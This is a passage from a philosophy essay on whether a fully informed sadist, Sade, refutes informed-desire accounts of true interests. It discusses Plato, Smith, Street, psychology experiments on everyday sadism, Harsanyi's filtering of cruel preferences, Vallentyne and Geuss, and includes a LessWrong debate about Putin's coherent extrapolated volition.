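Kate Manne, whom Brunero also discusses, starts from the practice of reasoning with other people. She holds that something is a reason for a person only if that person would recognise it as one after the best possible adviser had reasoned with them. This adviser is fully informed, wishes the person well and is the most likely to persuade them on moral matters. Unlike Railton's A+, the adviser need not be a version of the person advised, so Sade's adviser could be kind. But if nothing the adviser said could persuade Sade, Manne's condition would leave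 him without a reason to stop, as Williams's does.

Brunero concludes that none of these newer arguments gives sufficient grounds for accepting Williams's view. When the account defines reasons, the Sade objection therefore remains open to dispute. It assumes that Sade must have a reason to stop, and followers of Williams will not accept this, though people who already believe in reasons that do not depend on motivation can.

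### Is Sade irrational?

If the account defines rational desire, step 4 has to be the claim that nobody could rationally want to torture people for its own sake. This is harder to defend than the claim that Sade has a reason to stop, because a person can ignore a reason without reasoning badly. Williams originally took his opponents to be accusing the husband of irrationality. He later conceded to Scanlon that they could call the husband unreasonable instead.

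Sade may have no conflicting desires and make no mistakes about the facts or about how to get what he wants. A neo-Humean like Hubin would then have no grounds for calling his cruelty irrational. A philosopher who shares Parfit's view of the Tuesday man could still say that some intrinsic desires are contrary to reason, but would need a different argument to show that Sade's are. Unlike the Tuesday man, Sade does not prefer the worse of two pains for himself, and he can explain what he likes about other people's pain.

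## Would a fully informed sadist stay cruel?

The Sade objection assumes that a person with perfect knowledge could still want to torture people for its own sake. Some philosophers deny this because they think anyone who understood enough would stop wanting to be cruel.

One possible sadist who would stay cruel when fully informed is enough for the objection. But if real sadists would lose their cruelty on learning the facts, a perfect-knowledge account could still give acceptable answers about everyone who exists.

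### Socrates on the tyrant Archelaus

The strongest denial is in Plato's *Gorgias*. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, envies tyrants because they can kill or banish anyone they like. His example is Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. Socrates replies that such a tyrant does what he sees fit but not what he wants.

Socrates distinguishes means from ends. People who drink bitter medicine want health, not the drink, and merchants who risk a sea voyage want the money it will bring. Similarly, a tyrant kills because he thinks he will be better off. If killing makes him worse off, he has not got what he wanted. Socrates believes that committing injustice is the worst thing that can happen to a person, so he concludes that Archelaus is a failure by his own standards.

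Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, finds two easily confused claims in Plato. The Appearance thesis is that people desire only what they take to be good, while the Reality thesis is that they can desire only what is in fact good. Suppose Archelaus says he wants to be the most powerful man in Macedonia. On the Appearance thesis he does want this, because he wrongly believes that power without wisdom is good, but on the Reality thesis, taken literally, he does not.

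Barney borrows a comparison from the scholar Gerasimos Santas. If a diner who wants pepper reaches for the salt by mistake, someone might warn him, "You don't really want that!" The diner would presumably agree as soon as he looked at the label. Archelaus would be harder to convince, because his mistake may involve a network of false beliefs about what is valuable, as well as a failure to know himself.

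Scholars disagree about how literally to take the Reality thesis. Rachana Kamtekar interprets Plato as saying that vicious people do desire bad things, but that "wanting" is a deeper and partly hidden attitude that aims only at the good. Whether people are satisfied once they get what they were after may reveal this attitude. Barney thinks Plato meant something more modest, that people always desire what seems good to them, but in doing so are trying to find what really is good, much as people forming beliefs are trying to find what is true.

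None of these interpretations implies that ordinary facts would reform Archelaus. He already knows whom he killed and what he gained by it. If Socrates is right, Archelaus doesn't know that injustice is bad for him. Learning this might change his mind, but it is an evaluative fact, which defenders of a perfect-knowledge account have to leave out of the informed self's information. Socrates's view therefore supports objectivism more than it supports perfect-knowledge accounts.

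His argument also suits Archelaus better than Sade, because Archelaus killed to get a throne, while someone who tortures for the sake of it is not making a mistake about means. In another dialogue, the *Meno*, Socrates argues that nobody wants what they know is harmful, because harm makes people miserable and nobody wants to be miserable. One objection is that people sometimes want a thing even though they know it will make them unhappy. Barney avoids this objection by interpreting Plato as claiming only that people want things because they see them as valuable in some way, for example as pleasant. But Sade could accept that claim, since his libertines think torture is one of the greatest pleasures.

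### Would rational people come to want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational. His argument doesn't depend on Plato's view of the good. For Smith, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent. Someone who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a colleague when they are in trouble might come to want to help anyone in trouble, including strangers, because the general desire makes sense of the particular ones.

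Smith thought this process would lead all fully rational people to the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, whatever they wanted at the start. This allows for differences in taste, because a person's tastes are among their circumstances. Everyone could agree that beer drinkers have a reason to go to the pub and wine drinkers to go elsewhere. Smith pointed out that people argue about reasons as if there were a right answer, and that moral argument has already produced agreement on some subjects, such as slavery. He accepted that if fully rational people's desires would not converge, there would be no normative reasons.

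Sobel argued against Smith in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999). A cruel person illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a man enjoys humiliating his servant, his brother and his business rivals. He could make these desires more coherent by adopting a general desire to humiliate people, and he would then want to humiliate strangers too. He becomes crueller by the same procedure that makes a kind person kinder. Smith could prevent this by adding that rational deliberation favours kind desires over cruel ones, but he would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

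Most people have both benevolent and cruel desires, and they might have to give up one kind to be coherent. A man who loves his daughter and enjoys frightening other people's children may be troubled when he notices that the children are alike. But coherence doesn't determine which attitude he should change. He could also keep both, since wanting his own daughter to be happy does not contradict wanting other children to be afraid.

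Agreement about slavery is also weak evidence of how full information would affect someone with no sympathy for his victims. Reaching that agreement took wars and revolts as well as arguments, and the people whom the arguments persuaded presumably already had some sympathy for the enslaved.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula is a standard example of a person whom no argument of this kind could persuade. This imaginary version of the Roman emperor aims to make other people suffer, and his beliefs and values fit together perfectly, so he has no hidden sympathy for a critic to appeal to.

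*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about an article by Sharon Street, explains how the main schools of metaethics respond to the fully informed sadist. Followers of Kant think he could not exist, because respect for human dignity is part of being an agent. Moral realists, who believe that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. Humeans think he could exist and could have a reason to torture people.

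The Kantian response would save the perfect-knowledge account, but it is hard to defend. Christine Korsgaard, its best-known recent advocate, argues that people who act for reasons must value their own humanity, and that this commits them to valuing everyone else's. Caligula could accept that he must value his own humanity, meaning his ability to choose and pursue his aims, but he might say he values it because it is his. A Kantian has to show that this answer is incoherent as well as selfish, and many philosophers doubt that anyone has done so.

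Street, a Humean, holds that X is a reason for someone to do Y if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a series of "ideally coherent eccentrics", including Caligula, the grass counter and Parfit's man who does not care about future Tuesdays. Street imagines them in much more detail than other philosophers had, and accepts what follows.

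How irrational the Tuesday man seems depends on whether he minds the pain when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, begins with her point that if he does start to mind it, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. If he doesn't, he has no regrets, and it becomes unclear whether he is in agony at all, since some patients given morphine report that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. In that case he seems very unusual, but not obviously irrational.

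The more coherent Caligula's values become, the less he resembles the real emperor or anyone else. If he loved his sister, he would have to want her to suffer too, or justify making an exception for her. He might enjoy company, but he could not value it as most people do, because he would prefer his companions to be in pain.

*Objectivity and Truth* lists Street's four replies to people who find her view repugnant. First, hardly any actual human being could meet the conditions for being an ideally coherent Caligula. Second, if we imagined him fully and vividly, the idea that he has a reason to torture would probably seem less counterintuitive. Third, his reasons would not be reasons for us, so we could still condemn him. Fourth, we would be within our rights to stop him.

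Street's point that such a Caligula would be rare does not rescue a definition of true interests. Her claim about vividness seems partly right. A cat has its own reasons, so to speak, for playing with a mouse, and a sufficiently alien Caligula might strike us the same way. But imagining the scene vividly also means imagining his victims, who are still human, and that makes it harder to accept that he has a reason. The remaining replies concern what other people may think and do. They make Street's view easier to accept, but she must still say that Caligula has a reason to torture.

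In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) tries to make room in Street's theory for objective moral judgements. Hopster proposes that a judgement is objective if it holds from every standpoint, even if it is not true independently of everyone's attitudes. But the judgement that people should not torture for fun seems not to hold from the standpoint of the ideally coherent Caligula. A follower of Hopster could count only the standpoints of actual people, but would then have to explain why merely possible ones do not matter.

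Hopster also questions how much objectivity ordinary people believe in. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, most participants considered abortion in the first three months of pregnancy a moral issue, but it was classified as objective in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. These results suggest that people do not ordinarily treat every moral question as having one right answer. But torturing people for fun is presumably more like the bank robbery than like abortion, so the results do not make it much easier to accept what Street says about Caligula.

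Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a fully informed and coherent sadist. Those who deny that he is possible rely on a further premise about what is good, how rational people deliberate or what agents must value. Each of these premises is at least as controversial as the Sade case.

### Experiments on people who enjoy hurting others

Psychologists have tested something close to Hobbes's claim that nobody desires cruelty for its own sake. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) offered 71 participants a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring the pain of ice water. The bugs had names, and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs from being harmed.

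Nineteen participants chose to kill the bugs and another nineteen chose to help kill them. The killers had the highest average scores on a questionnaire about sadism. In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this was easy, people who scored high on other unpleasant traits, such as psychopathy, also did it. When they first had to earn the opportunity by completing a boring task, only those who scored high on sadism were willing.

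People who will do tedious work to hurt a stranger seem to want more than convenience, but they may want the pleasure of hurting someone, not the hurting itself. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, looked at that pleasure in eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. More sadistic people were more aggressive towards both innocent people and people who had provoked them. They also felt more pleasure while being aggressive, which accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression. But they tended to feel worse afterwards.

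This last result might help a defender of the perfect-knowledge account, depending on why the sadists' mood fell. Perhaps, like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, they did not foresee how they would feel. If they felt guilty, a vivid forecast of the guilt might put them off cruelty. If they were only sorry that the fun had ended, the forecast might lead them to prolong the cruelty. A sadist who wanted the victim to suffer and did not care about his own mood might ignore the forecast altogether.

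In *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, Pfattheicher, Lazarević, Westgate and colleagues (2021) later used a version of the grinder to study boredom. Participants watched either a dull video or an interesting one, with a grinder and some named maggots beside them. Of the 67 people who watched the dull video, 12 put at least one maggot in the grinder, compared with 1 of the 62 who watched the interesting one. In further experiments, boredom made people in general more cruel when they had nothing else to do, but when they had alternatives, it did so only among those who already scored high on sadism.

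So some people do seem to be cruel to relieve boredom, and information about better ways to relieve it might stop them. The people who chose cruelty despite having alternatives are closer to the Sade case, but they were far from fully informed. They had not vividly imagined the victim's experience or reflected on how they had come to enjoy hurting others. Some were also deceived, since the bugs that Buckels and colleagues provided were unharmed. Telling them this would presumably have spoiled their pleasure, but it would not have made them kinder.

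### What Sade's novels suggest about the cruel will

The cruel characters in Sade's novels have thought about their cruelty for much longer than laboratory subjects have. Roche argues that the sadistic will looks pathological in Sade's work, perhaps despite his intentions.

Part of the evidence is Sade's theory of pleasure. He believed that pleasure consists of physical movements in the brain, and that more violent movements produce more intense pleasure. Horrific experiences should therefore be among the most pleasant, at least for people who have become used to milder ones. But he also believed that the imagination determines whether a sensation is pleasant or painful, and that people can control their imaginations. Roche points out that on this theory, with enough training, someone could learn to enjoy any sensation. A fully informed libertine would know that he did not need victims, because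 he could train himself to enjoy something else.

The libertines are also never satisfied. They soon tire of torturing and murdering individuals, and even of burning down cities or committing genocide. In *The 120 Days of Sodom*, the character Curval complains that there are only two or three crimes worth committing, and says he has often longed to snatch the sun out of the universe or use it to burn the world. He sounds more like an addict who needs a larger dose than a man who has discovered what he really wants.

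Roche's interpretation makes the libertines weaker examples of people who chose cruelty after reflection. But a pathological desire need not rest on ignorance, as Geuss's gin drinker shows. Curval knows that his crimes leave him unsatisfied, and he concludes that he needs bigger ones. It is also unclear why a libertine would train himself to enjoy something harmless, even if he learned that he could, unless he already wanted to stop hurting people.

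### Would Vladimir Putin's informed wishes be bad?

Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) started a debate on the online forum LessWrong about how an actual ruler would turn out if he were fully informed. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. Habryka applied the idea to Putin alone, supposing that he had everything he wanted, no longer had to fight to stay in power, could make himself smarter and wiser, and could learn any fact.

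Habryka does not think all minds would converge under these conditions, and he accepts that some would still want others to suffer after any amount of reflection. But he claims such people are rare, even among dictators. He thinks Putin has done terrible things, but he argues that much of what looks like cruelty in autocrats comes from their position. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he personally prefers. Putin also has friends, and probably loves some people and wishes them well. Without the need to hold on to power, Putin would probably want a world full of flourishing people.

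Habryka also suspects that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. Every nation tends to see foreign leaders as villains, but leaders rise mainly through competence. He guessed that Putin was at about the 90th percentile for evil, and put the chance that he took an active, lasting pleasure in torture at around 3%. Habryka more or less admits that these are guesses, and there is no way to check them.

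Thane Ruthenis, who wrote one of the main replies, thought plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorising people gives a different pleasure from being admired. He also described a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. Habryka expected this wish to disappear once the zealot learned that his religion was false. Ruthenis answered that the wish might outlast the zealot's belief in God, because it might have become part of his idea of a just world. People can keep wanting things after they have forgotten or rejected their original reasons.

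Another commenter similarly argued that a dictator who has had to be ruthless for decades may come to value ruthlessness for its own sake, and would then defend it even if he no longer needed it. If this is common, Habryka could be right about why dictators do cruel things, but that wouldn't show that they would stop.

One commenter offered a more hopeful view of sadists, suggesting that they want the feeling of power and would stop dominating people if it began to make them feel awful. They might therefore be content with the feeling alone, without any victims. Habryka rejected this argument, although it would have supported his conclusion, because the same reasoning would turn every preference into a preference for enjoyment. A parent who looks after a sick child all night does not just want to feel like a good parent, and a sadist might likewise want actual power over others.

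Several people thought Habryka was applying his arguments unevenly. He had suggested that a ruler who wanted victims or admirers only as a means to something else would end up with artificial ones that could not suffer, since real suffering would serve no purpose. One critic asked why the same ruler would bother to create beings who were really happy. Another objected that people who enjoy torture could find as much depth and variety in it as others find in art, and would care about the details. Habryka agreed that an active preference for torture would be a much harder case, but thought such a preference was extremely rare.

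Others doubted that Putin would reflect at all, since he might make himself cleverer without questioning his values, or refuse to listen to anything that implied he was a bad person. Althaus argues more generally on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who endorse their own malevolence on reflection deliberately resist having it changed. A refusal to reflect is a serious problem for anyone who wants to improve a dictator, but not for a perfect-knowledge account, which does not require him to agree to learn anything.

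A desire is more of a threat to the account if it gives someone a reason to keep it during reflection. One commenter imagined a man who hates Bob and wants him to suffer as much as possible. Habryka found it hard to see how such hatred could survive reflection, since it seemed like a compulsion the man would be glad to lose. The commenter agreed that some people would be glad to lose it, but others might realise that Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him, and count that as a reason to keep hating him. Understanding how reflection might soften him could also help such a man guard against it.

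## If he stays cruel, is getting what he wants good for him?

Suppose Sade learns everything, makes no mistakes and still wants to torture people. The simplest way to keep the perfect-knowledge account is to accept that torturing them is good for him and deny that this makes it right.

### Good for Sade and still wrong

Railton can accept this because he defines rightness separately from a person's good. Sade's good depends on what his informed self would want him to want, while rightness depends on what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Railton calls this standard rationality from a social point of view, and an action is right to the extent that it comes close to meeting the standard.

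The interests that count are true interests because they are based on full information. Sade's interest in torturing a woman therefore counts, but so does her interest in not being tortured. If she would lose more than he would gain, torturing her is wrong even though it is good for him. Railton expects such conflicts and says there "can be no guarantee" that what is rational for one person is also rational from the social point of view.

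He also accepts that Sade may have no reason to do what is right. He compares morality with logic to show that a standard can apply to someone who has no reason to meet it. In his example, a man has mixed up his memories of two old acquaintances, and as a result two of his beliefs contradict each other. Logically, the man ought not to hold both. But the contradiction does him no harm, and finding it would mean checking everything he believes, so he may have no reason to bother.

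On Railton's view, Sade ought not to torture people, whether or not he has a reason to stop. If duties applied only to people with a reason to obey them, anyone could escape morality by having "knavish desires". Gilbert Harman, who tied duties to reasons, thought it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have murdered millions, though he was willing to call Hitler evil. Railton finds it much odder to call someone evil while denying that he ought to have acted differently.

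The comparison with logic is not perfect, because the man in the example probably cares about having true beliefs and would correct the contradiction if he noticed it, whereas Sade could agree that torture fails an impartial test and not care. Railton thinks most people do want to justify their conduct from a general standpoint, and cites the sacrifices they have made for religions and ideologies that claimed to offer one. Sade may be an exception, but he would still be acting wrongly.

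### Does the sadist really benefit?

Many people would reject the first half of this reply because they doubt that cruelty can be good for anyone. Law (2008) argues in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* that it can, and separates whether a pleasure benefits someone from whether a life full of such pleasures would be a good one. A life spent throwing balls of paper into a bin would be a poor life. But if two people's lives are identical except that one of them gets a moment's pleasure from a good throw, that person is slightly better off.

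Law then imagines three people near a public torture session. A good person is sickened by it, a sadist enjoys it, and a second sadist, who would have enjoyed it, walks past without noticing. Law is willing to grant that the good person is the best off, since sadists miss many other sources of happiness. But the sadist who saw the torture seems better off than the one who missed it, because their characters are equally bad and only he got pleasure from it.

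Perhaps watching made the second man even more cruel, and so took him further from real happiness. Law answers by supposing that both sadists are already so hardened that one more session makes no difference. The sadist might also hate himself afterwards. Law replies that a sadist need not hate himself, and that even if every sadist did, the pleasure would still have been good in itself, despite its bad effects.

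Robert Adams, one of the philosophers Law criticises, holds that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent, so enjoying torture does not make a life better. Fred Feldman describes, but does not endorse, a form of hedonism on which a pleasure's value depends on whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. On views like these, the sadist who watched need not be any better off than the one who walked past.

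Geoffrey Scarre argues more directly that people need self-respect to live well, and that self-respect requires respect for others, which sadists lack. Scarre considers a racist who abuses people he regards as inferior and thinks well of himself, and replies that the racist is missing a deeper self-respect and more rewarding relationships. Law points out that someone can miss a greater benefit and still gain a smaller one. The racist might also respect himself for his honesty in business or his kindness to his family.

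Law adds that cruel pleasure feels much like the pleasure of good company or a good book, and challenges opponents to explain why cruel pleasure should not benefit people too. This challenge has little force against Adams, who denies that the value of a pleasure depends only on how it feels. But a defender of the perfect-knowledge account can't easily use Adams's answer, because the account bases a person's good on what they would want if informed, whether or not it deserves to be wanted. It therefore gives no reason to exclude cruelty.

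Heathwood agrees with Law about the sadist. He discusses Feldman's example of a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and succeeds. Heathwood suggests that we are outraged partly because such a horrible man is doing so well, and that a theory on which he was doing badly could not explain this injustice. That seems at least partly right, but we might be just as angry that he is unpunished and enjoying himself, even if we had no view on whether the enjoyment is good for him.

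### Leaving cruel desires out of the total

If Sade does benefit, anyone who judges actions by adding up people's interests has to decide whether to count his benefit. Harsanyi, in his essay in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, conceded that a sadistic preference may be one of a person's true preferences, but excluded it from the social total along with envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our duties to other people come from general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. He still counted a sadist as a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

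An example with invented numbers shows what difference the exclusion makes. Sade wants to torture a woman in a public square. She would lose 1,000 units of well-being, he would gain 100, and each onlooker would gain 2 from watching her suffer. With n onlookers, torture would change total well-being by 100 + 2n − 1,000, so torture would increase the total if there were more than 450 onlookers.

| Onlookers | Total, counting cruel pleasures | Total, leaving them out |
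|---|---|---|
| 0 | −900 | −1,000 |
| 100 | −700 | −1,000 |
| 450 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 451 | +2 | −1,000 |
| 1,000 | +1,100 | −1,000 |

Railton's standard of rightness has no such filter, and he describes his theory as aggregative and maximising. If these numbers measured true interests, he would apparently have to approve of the torture once 451 people were watching. He compares two people's interests by asking whose satisfaction would matter more to someone who imagined being each of them, with full and vivid information. That might make the victim's loss far larger than 1,000 units, but as long as the loss is finite and each onlooker gains some fixed amount, a large enough crowd would outweigh it.

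Law thinks the crowds in such examples only make a more basic problem easier to see. Even with no onlookers, Sade's pleasure raises the total from −1,000 to −900, and many people find it offensive to count that pleasure at all. Law also describes a superhero who causes criminals no more suffering than he must, but enjoys causing it. If his pleasure counts, the world is better than if he did the same work without pleasure. Under Harsanyi's filter, the two worlds are equally good. Someone who thinks the superhero's enjoyment makes the world worse would need to penalize cruel pleasures as well as filter them out.

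The filter also doesn't stop many small, innocent gains from outweighing one person's agony. Suppose the town gives everyone the day off for a public torture, and each onlooker gains half a unit from spending it with friends. This pleasure isn't antisocial, so it passes the filter. The filtered total is now 0.5n − 1,000, which favours torture once there are more than 2,000 onlookers. A utilitarian would reply that the town should give people a holiday without torturing anyone. That is surely right, but only if the town has that option.

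### Where does the filter come from?

Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences even when they are fully informed, so full information does not justify the exclusion. Sen and Williams ask what makes a preference antisocial. Two people who want the same job get in each other's way, so he presumably does not mean every preference that conflicts with someone else's. He might mean preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences, but these would include his own objection to envy and many other moral attitudes. They conclude that his motive is "a simple moral one", which no formal rule can capture.

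Harsanyi more or less admitted that he had no rule. He mentioned the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, and regretted that Nelson gave no clear test for telling them apart.

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, looks for a justification that appeals to people's own preferences as far as possible. Goodin distinguishes between filtering the results of a collective decision and filtering its inputs. A right not to be tortured filters results, because it would protect the woman in the square however large the crowd. Laundering preferences filters inputs, because it means refusing to count some preferences at all. Goodin thinks rights alone are not enough, since officials who weigh the pleasure of watching the woman suffer have already humiliated her, even if they find that her rights forbid the torture.

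Some of Goodin's reasons for laundering preferences fit ordinary people better than Sade. People sometimes choose things they don't really prefer, for example out of ignorance, or have desires they wish they didn't. They might also agree to give up their nastier preferences if everyone else did the same. But Sade is fully informed and glad to be cruel. If he is also powerful enough not to fear other people's cruelty, he gains nothing from such an agreement.

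Another of Goodin's reasons applies specifically to sadists. It builds on Jon Elster's reading of Hegel, in which a master gets no real recognition from a slave he treats as a thing. Goodin argues similarly that a sadist finds kicking a man more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises that the man has greater dignity. The sadist's desire to humiliate people therefore implies a preference that public policy should respect human dignity, and policymakers can act on that implied preference while ignoring his demands.

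This is clever, and it partly applies to Saint-Fond, who enjoys comparing himself with his victim. But Saint-Fond could want society to respect human dignity in general and make an exception for the girl he is torturing. A sadist who simply liked screams might not care about dignity at all.

Goodin's last reason is Harsanyi's point that we count other people's preferences out of sympathy, and sympathy can hardly require us to help sadists. This does apply to Sade, but sympathy is a reason for caring about other people's interests, not part of what makes something good for Sade. Goodin allows that we may want to exclude more preferences than his arguments cover, and that we would then have to appeal to ideals that do not depend on what people want.

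### A compromise between counting and ignoring

In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Vallentyne (1991) thinks it is a mistake either to count suspect pleasures in full or to ignore them completely. In Vallentyne's example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. He likes both equally, and she likes only disco. Disco gives each of them 60 units. Opera gives Maria nothing, but it gives Robert 120, because he gets an extra 60 from making her listen to music she dislikes. Both options total 120, but it seems wrong to deprive Maria of disco just because Robert is malicious. If Robert's malicious pleasure isn't counted, disco has the higher total, 120 to 60.

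Now suppose Maria has a meddlesome desire of her own. She wants Robert to listen to opera, and this desire is strong enough that opera gives her 70 units overall. Opera is now better for both of them, with 120 units for Robert and 70 for Maria. But if we ignored all the suspect pleasures, we would still have to choose disco.

Vallentyne's solution starts with the options that would be permissible if suspect pleasures did not count. Then, counting all pleasures, it rules out any option that leaves someone worse off than each of those options would. If any remaining option has the highest total when all pleasures count, that option should be chosen. The result is disco in the first case and opera in the second.

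If cruel pleasures do not count, the best option in the square is to leave the woman alone. Torture would make her worse off than that, so no number of people enjoying her pain could justify it. But if the town could stage a fake torture with willing actors, without making anyone worse off, the crowd's enjoyment would be a reason to put on the show. Harsanyi's filter would exclude that enjoyment.

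The compromise seems better than either extreme, although it doesn't help with the innocent pleasures of the day off. It also doesn't specify which pleasures are suspect, since that depends on the moral theory. Vallentyne limits the harm that cruel desires can do to others but doesn't explain how to identify those desires.

### Counting only desires about one's own life

We might be able to sort desires by what they are about, without judging whether they are good or bad. Parfit gave a reason for doing this that doesn't involve cruelty. A man meets a stranger with a fatal disease, feels sorry for him and strongly wants him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without the man's knowledge. It is hard to believe that the cure is good for the man who pitied him. Heathwood considers this kind of case a better objection to simple desire theories than any case of an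 immoral desire.

A natural response is that only desires about a person's own life affect that person's good. This excludes some malicious desires. If a man wants a former business partner to die in pain, but never expects to hear whether he did, the desire is about the partner's life, so it would not count. The restriction would also settle a case from Sen and Williams, in which Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. What Ms B reads is not part of Mr A's life, so only his desire about his own reading would count.

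Besides wanting someone to suffer, Sade wants to inflict the pain himself and enjoy doing it, and both would be events in his own life. Mark Overvold proposed that a person's good depends only on desires for things that could not happen unless that person existed. Sade cannot torture anyone unless he exists, so his desire passes this test.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) treats personal preferences based on preferences about other people as a separate problem. Sade's desire seems to be a mixture of this sort, since the enjoyment would be his but depends on someone else's pain.

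A stricter rule would count only desires that aren't about other people. This would exclude Sade's desire to torture people, but not his desire to enjoy himself. If he enjoyed nothing else as much, torture would still be good for him as a means to enjoyment. The stricter rule would also exclude a woman's desires to raise a happy child and to be loved by her husband, things most people would consider central to a good life.

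### Immoral, ill-informed and pointless desires

Heathwood's wider discussion of defective desires helps explain why it is so hard to remove Sade's desire without a moral judgement. In one case he discusses, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river he doesn't know is polluted. As with the diner's cherry pie, the harm comes only from the later effects. To show this, Heathwood compares the man's life with and without the drink, up to a few minutes afterwards, and finds that he is better off if he drinks.

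The grass counter's desire has no such hidden harms. Heathwood separates excellence from well-being in that case and virtue from well-being in the terrorist's, so on his view a terrible character does not make the terrorist's life go badly for him. If Heathwood is right, only the thirsty man's desire is bad for the person who has it, and it is also the only one of the three that we would expect more information to change.

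The table compares what full information, Harsanyi's filter and Overvold's version of the self-regarding restriction would do to five desires.

| Desire | Would full information remove it? | Would Harsanyi's filter exclude it? | Would the restriction exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drink from the polluted river | Probably | No | No |
| To count blades of grass | Not necessarily | No | No |
| For an enemy abroad to suffer | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
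| To enjoy torturing someone | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| For a sick stranger to recover | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

As an answer to the Sade objection, the restriction gets the last two rows backwards, because it keeps the desire to torture and discards the desire for a stranger to recover. This is less strange in a theory of well-being, since the stranger's recovery may do nothing for someone who never hears about it. But using the restriction to decide which desires society should satisfy would give weight to Sade's pleasure and none to people's concern for strangers.

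### What each reply costs

It is harder to accept that cruelty is good for Sade if people always have a reason to do what is good for them. Heathwood believes they do, and accepts that the terrorist has a reason to do what he does. He adds that this gives nobody else a reason to help him. On his view, other people's reasons depend on how good the outcome would be overall, which may depend on whether people deserve their well-being and whether it comes from a decent source.

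Critical theorists would find this harder to accept, because emancipating Sade would make him more dangerous. They could follow Railton, who thinks we should stop trying to prove that morality is compelling no matter what a person wants. He thinks we should instead ask how to change society so that people more often have reason to act morally. This seems a sensible aim for most people, but critical theorists would still need a separate moral theory to explain why nobody should emancipate Sade.

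Harsanyi filters out cruel preferences only when he adds up everyone's preferences, so cruelty can remain in Sade's true interests. Someone could instead define true interests so that they never include anything cruel. Sade's desire would then no longer be a counterexample, but his true interests would no longer be simply what he would want if he knew everything. Telling him that torture was against his true interests might then only mean that it was wrong.

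## Do better conditions or objective goods define true interests better than knowledge does?

Geuss's other definition, the optimal-conditions account, might exclude cruelty from Sade's true interests if he would not have become cruel without deprivation or coercion. Objectivists could say that cruelty is bad for him even if he never agrees.

The Frankfurt School had its own reasons for doubting that knowledge was enough. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno treated the cruelty in Sade's *Juliette* as an outcome of Enlightenment reason. They thought that if reason only finds means to given ends, it can provide no fundamental argument against murder.

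### Desires that information cannot restore

In 1832 the English radical William Benbow blamed the submission of the poor on "want of knowledge of their own worth and power". If he was right, the remedy is to inform them. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces the theory that false consciousness preserves domination to explanations like Benbow's.

But hardship can also change what people want. Gilabert, drawing on Jon Elster, mentions people who lower their aspirations to avoid the frustration of wanting what they think they cannot have. Imagine a woman who gave up the idea of studying when she was ten because her family needed her wages. At forty she learns that courses are free, that she is clever enough and that most students enjoy them. Knowing this may not revive her wish to study. If it doesn't, a perfect-knowledge account implies that studying is not in her true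 interest. An optimal-conditions account might imply that it is, since she would probably have wanted to study if her family had had enough money.

Geuss may have been right that perfect knowledge and optimal conditions depend on each other, since people who live under threat have little chance to find out what would satisfy them, and people who don't know their options are not fully free. But if perfect knowledge requires optimal conditions, the second account doesn't help with Sade. A Sade who knew everything would already live in optimal conditions and still be cruel. The account helps only if someone can have one without the other, as the woman who left school seems to.

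According to Gilabert, Geuss recognised that some people might form monstrous interests even with perfect knowledge, but thought that objecting on this ground relied on too moralistic a view of ideology critique. That answer suits a critic who only wants to free people from delusions, but monstrous interests would still count among people's true interests.

### Would a better upbringing have changed Sade?

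If we applied the optimal-conditions account to Sade at forty, by removing every threat and shortage from his life, he would probably carry on as before, with fewer obstacles. The account has a better chance of answering the objection if we imagine him in good conditions from birth.

Some cruelty surely comes from violence or neglect in childhood. But the historical Sade belonged to an old noble family, so poverty does not explain his tastes. A defender could look for less obvious harms, such as floggings at school. However, if we assume every cruel adult suffered some hidden harm, no evidence about anyone's childhood could count against the claim that cruelty comes from bad conditions. It also seems logically possible for someone to grow up safe, free and well fed and still enjoy hurting people.

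Even if a better upbringing would have made Sade kind, the kind Sade would have been so different from the actual one that his wishes might have little to do with the actual Sade's good. Loeb and Rosati had the same worry about informed selves.

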